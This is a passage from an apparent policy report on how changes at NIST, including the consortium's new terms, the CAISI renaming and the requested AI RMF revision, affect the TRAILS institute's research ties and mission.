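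In March, Wired reported that NIST had reworded the consortium's agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* reproduces the article. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, along with work on labelling synthetic content. It now asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

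NIST's later invitation to new members partly supports this. In October 2026 NIST listed 11 fields of expertise it wanted, compared with 17 in 2023. TRAILS would still qualify easily, since the new list includes explainability, psychometrics and governance. But the list no longer includes fairness or human-AI interaction, two of TRAILS's main subjects.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of its work stayed the same, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. CAISI would still test systems, write guidance and make voluntary agreements with developers, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its new tasks included arguing against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries.

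Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had too often been justified as national security and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. This criticism fits Biden's executive order, which imposed some reporting duties on AI developers, better than it fits the institute. NIST had no power to regulate, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to its tests voluntarily.

The renaming barely affected TRAILS, whose only known link to the institute was through the consortium. In March 2026, NIST gave CAISI five focus areas: spreading AI through the economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). TRAILS research could help with the first, because people are slow to adopt systems they distrust, but none of the five is about how people judge AI. The AI RMF remained with NIST's Information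 Technology Laboratory, outside CAISI.

### The request to revise the AI RMF

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House recommended that NIST revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains no other request to revise the framework. The White House did not ask NIST to drop fairness from the framework's seven characteristics or to change its four functions.

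The White House argued that AI will shape how people learn, work and consume media, so government policy must not interfere with free speech in these systems. It also wanted the AI that the government buys to reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". Even a voluntary framework might worry someone who holds this view, because it carries NIST's authority and a company could take a reference to misinformation as a hint to suppress lawful opinions.

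According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the deletions could constrain AI developers. The framework is voluntary, so the deletions could not stop a company from testing for whatever it likes. But an engineer would have a harder time getting a budget to test whether a system treats groups differently if NIST's guide no longer mentioned the subject.

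The revision's importance depends on how broadly NIST reads the request. The most obvious candidate for deletion is the category Govern 3, which prioritises workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risks. Misinformation is a less obvious target, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questioned how far the framework refers to it at all. The online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) contains general remarks about sustainability and the planet, which may or may not count as references to climate.

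NIST could therefore comply by making a few cuts. Even these would hurt TRAILS somewhat, since NSF's 2021 call had asked researchers to consider who is on a development team, and NIST could most easily use their findings in Govern 3. A broader revision could also remove passages on inequitable outcomes, which would affect much more of TRAILS's work.

In August 2026, more than a year after the request, NIST still described the revised version as "in progress". Meanwhile, it continued to build on the old version, releasing a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026. In November, NIST's *Trustworthy and responsible AI* still listed fairness and the mitigation of harmful bias among the building blocks of trustworthiness.

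Other parts of the Action Plan were more favourable to research like TRAILS's. The White House blamed slow adoption of AI partly on "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology". It also wanted NIST and NSF to support the science of evaluating AI, and NSF to invest in test beds open to many kinds of participants. It is unclear whether TRAILS influenced these parts. Several large companies submitted recommendations before the White House wrote the plan, and TRAILS could have done the same. No such submission appears in the news list on TRAILS's website in October 2026, but most items in the list are recent.

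### The consortium's new task groups

The White House also recommended convening the consortium, which had attracted little notice since its plenary. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST's short account of the plenary is a partial exception.

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. Some earlier work would continue, but the consortium would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI technology. NIST created six task groups and expected work to resume fully in August. It has not said which groups TRAILS belongs to, if any, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on TRAILS's research.

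| Task group | What NIST wants from it | Fit with TRAILS |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft | A draft standard for checking that a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use | Good, because a system's suitability depends partly on how people use it |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | A tool kit for a NIST programme that assesses AI's risks and impacts | Good, given TRAILS's work on participation and human judgment |
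| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A ranked list of gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation | Very good |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Ways to deal with misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks, for intelligence analysts | Partial; ARLIS is a more natural member |
| AI Documentation Cards | Templates for describing data, models, systems and tests | Partial, through research on governance and transparency |
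| Chemical and Biological Security | Shared methods for measuring these risks | Poor |

The evaluation and measurement group looks most useful to TRAILS because NIST wants it to collect open questions from many kinds of organisation. The wildfire office's question about reliance would fit there better than in any of the 2024 working groups. The consortium may therefore have more suitable work for TRAILS than before, even though NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and fairness from the list of skills it wanted. NIST also kept working on bias and misinformation after the Action Plan, as BENGAL's name and subjects show.

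### What members must now sign

Existing members did not have to reapply. NIST said in its May announcement that they "must sign" an amendment to their CRADA, but wrote in the formal notice published the same day that they "may be asked" to sign (NIST, 2026). The difference probably matters little, because by late July NIST had sent draft amendments to every original member with an active CRADA, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*.

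Each organisation must name everyone who takes part, including people who help informally or briefly and people who assist with the research without dealing with NIST or another member. New team members cannot start until NIST has returned a fully signed amendment that names them. This is awkward for a university, where a doctoral student might join a project in September and leave in May.

The amended CRADA also limits members' public statements about the consortium to three set sentences. In them, the member says that it is working with NIST on a new measurement science for AI and that NIST does not evaluate commercial products or endorse any product used. Members can repost NIST's own announcements, but the agency warns that it will take "appropriate action" if they say more. The disclaimer suggests that the limit is meant to stop companies from using their membership to imply government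 approval of their products, which is sensible. But the limit also applies to universities, and the University of Maryland's 2024 announcement that it had joined would go well beyond the text permitted today.

NIST's review rule poses a harder problem for academics. NIST tells members who plan an "external piece", such as an opinion article, to send in the draft so that its staff can review and clear it. It does not say whether a journal article, a preprint or a conference talk counts as an external piece, or whether the rule covers all writing on AI or only writing about the consortium. It also does not say how long clearance takes or what happens if NIST objects.

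Suppose a TRAILS researcher tests a measure of reliance in a task group and finds that it doesn't work. If the guidance is read narrowly, she can publish the result as long as she does not discuss the consortium, but then she may be unable to explain where her data came from. If it is read broadly, she needs clearance for the whole paper. If the TRAILS award paid for her time, she must also meet NSF's requirement to publish promptly. The CRADA may settle the question, but NIST gives the template only to qualifying applicants. NIST also shares the full list of the consortium's activities only with members, so outsiders will find it harder still to tell what TRAILS contributes.

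### The October 2026 member list

The member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 includes the University of Maryland, Cornell and TRAILS itself, which is listed as "Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (George Washington University)". Neither TRAILS nor George Washington was on the first list in 2024. The consortium now has members from three of the four TRAILS universities. Morgan State is still not listed. Its researchers might be able to take part through one of the other three, but that university would have to name them in its CRADA, and NIST expects a project team to consist of a member's own personnel.

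NIST does not say whether the organisations on the list have signed the amendment. The list has about 190 names, down from more than 290 members in December 2024, even though some organisations have joined since, such as Elon Musk's xAI, which was not a member when Meyer wrote in February 2025. NIST most likely removed members that did not sign, which would mean that Maryland, Cornell and George Washington signed. But some of the missing members may have left earlier, and NIST may have kept some that had not signed on the list while they negotiated, so the list does not prove that the three universities signed.

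### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in the executive branch. According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*, the new term better reflects the technology's promise and rapid progress. By 24 November, CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. As CAISSI, it requested comments on a draft guide in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

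The change of vocabulary had no visible effect on TRAILS's ties to NIST, but the draft guide might affect them. "Uplift" is the extra ability that AI gives people. Researchers measure it by comparing what people achieve with and without AI, much as Gor and colleagues did in their quiz. TRAILS researchers have until 22 February to comment on the draft.

### TRAILS's mission, grants and conference

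In November 2026, NIST's website still described TRAILS as jointly funded by NSF and NIST. It also still carried the mission TRAILS had announced in 2023, in which NIST had only replaced "AI" with "SI". That mission was to change AI from a practice driven mainly by technological innovation to one driven by ethics, human rights and the concerns of marginalised communities.

TRAILS itself had used different words when it announced a round of seed grants on 22 July 2025, the day before the Action Plan came out. It wrote that it wanted to change AI from a practice driven solely by technological development into one that encourages "tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on "human rights and human flourishing" (TRAILS, 2025). The new version keeps human rights but leaves out ethics and marginalised communities. TRAILS also now wanted to encourage innovation, which it had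 earlier said AI should depend on less.

"Competitiveness" and "human flourishing" also appeared in the consortium agreement that Wired had described in March. TRAILS did not say why it used these terms. It may have been adapting to the new administration, appealing to companies, or using phrases that were common at the time. GW Today's *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future* (March 2026) still describes the mission in the older terms of ethics, human rights and input from communities.

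TRAILS's projects changed less than the wording it used to describe them. In 2025 it awarded just over $750,000 to seven teams, including one studying wildfire evacuations and another studying copyright. A third team planned competitions in which members of the public look for flaws and biases in AI models, and a fourth asked young people and their families what they need in order to learn about AI. TRAILS had described a project in the previous round as addressing educational disparities driven by race and location. It did not mention race in describing the 2025 projects, but seven grants are too few to establish a trend.

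In August 2026, as Ventsias reported, TRAILS awarded just over $515,000 to five teams. The total was nearly a third lower than in 2025, but the average grant was still a little over $100,000. The new subjects included safer autonomous drones, AI policy for local governments and, according to TRAILS, teaching students to evaluate AI. TRAILS expects its teams to find larger grants elsewhere, and one early project on AI tools for teaching eventually led to a $4.5 million grant from the Gates and Walton foundations.

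No NIST employee was on any of the seven 2025 teams, but two were due to speak at TRAILS's second annual conference, "Evaluating AI", at George Washington University on 4 and 5 March 2026. The final agenda from TRAILS (2026) lists Razvan Amironesei on a panel about involving the public in evaluation, moderated by Shilton, and Jesse Dunietz on Aaronson's panel about voluntary AI governance, with speakers from Google and the California governor's office. NIST could use TRAILS research on both subjects, but an invitation to speak is not evidence that it has.

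One session was especially relevant to the gap between AI's performance in laboratory tests and in real use. In two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers drafted care plans and then received feedback from a language model. The feedback changed their diagnoses and prescriptions, and reviewers who looked only at the charts rated it well. But researchers found no significant improvement when they used physicians' assessments and laboratory results as the standard.

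In another session, Szajnfarber and Watkins planned to demonstrate a "sandbox" where researchers can try different ways for people and AI to share work. It resembles the test beds NSF wanted in 2021, but it belongs to George Washington University's separate Trustworthy AI initiative. The workshop was meant to explore how TRAILS researchers might use it.
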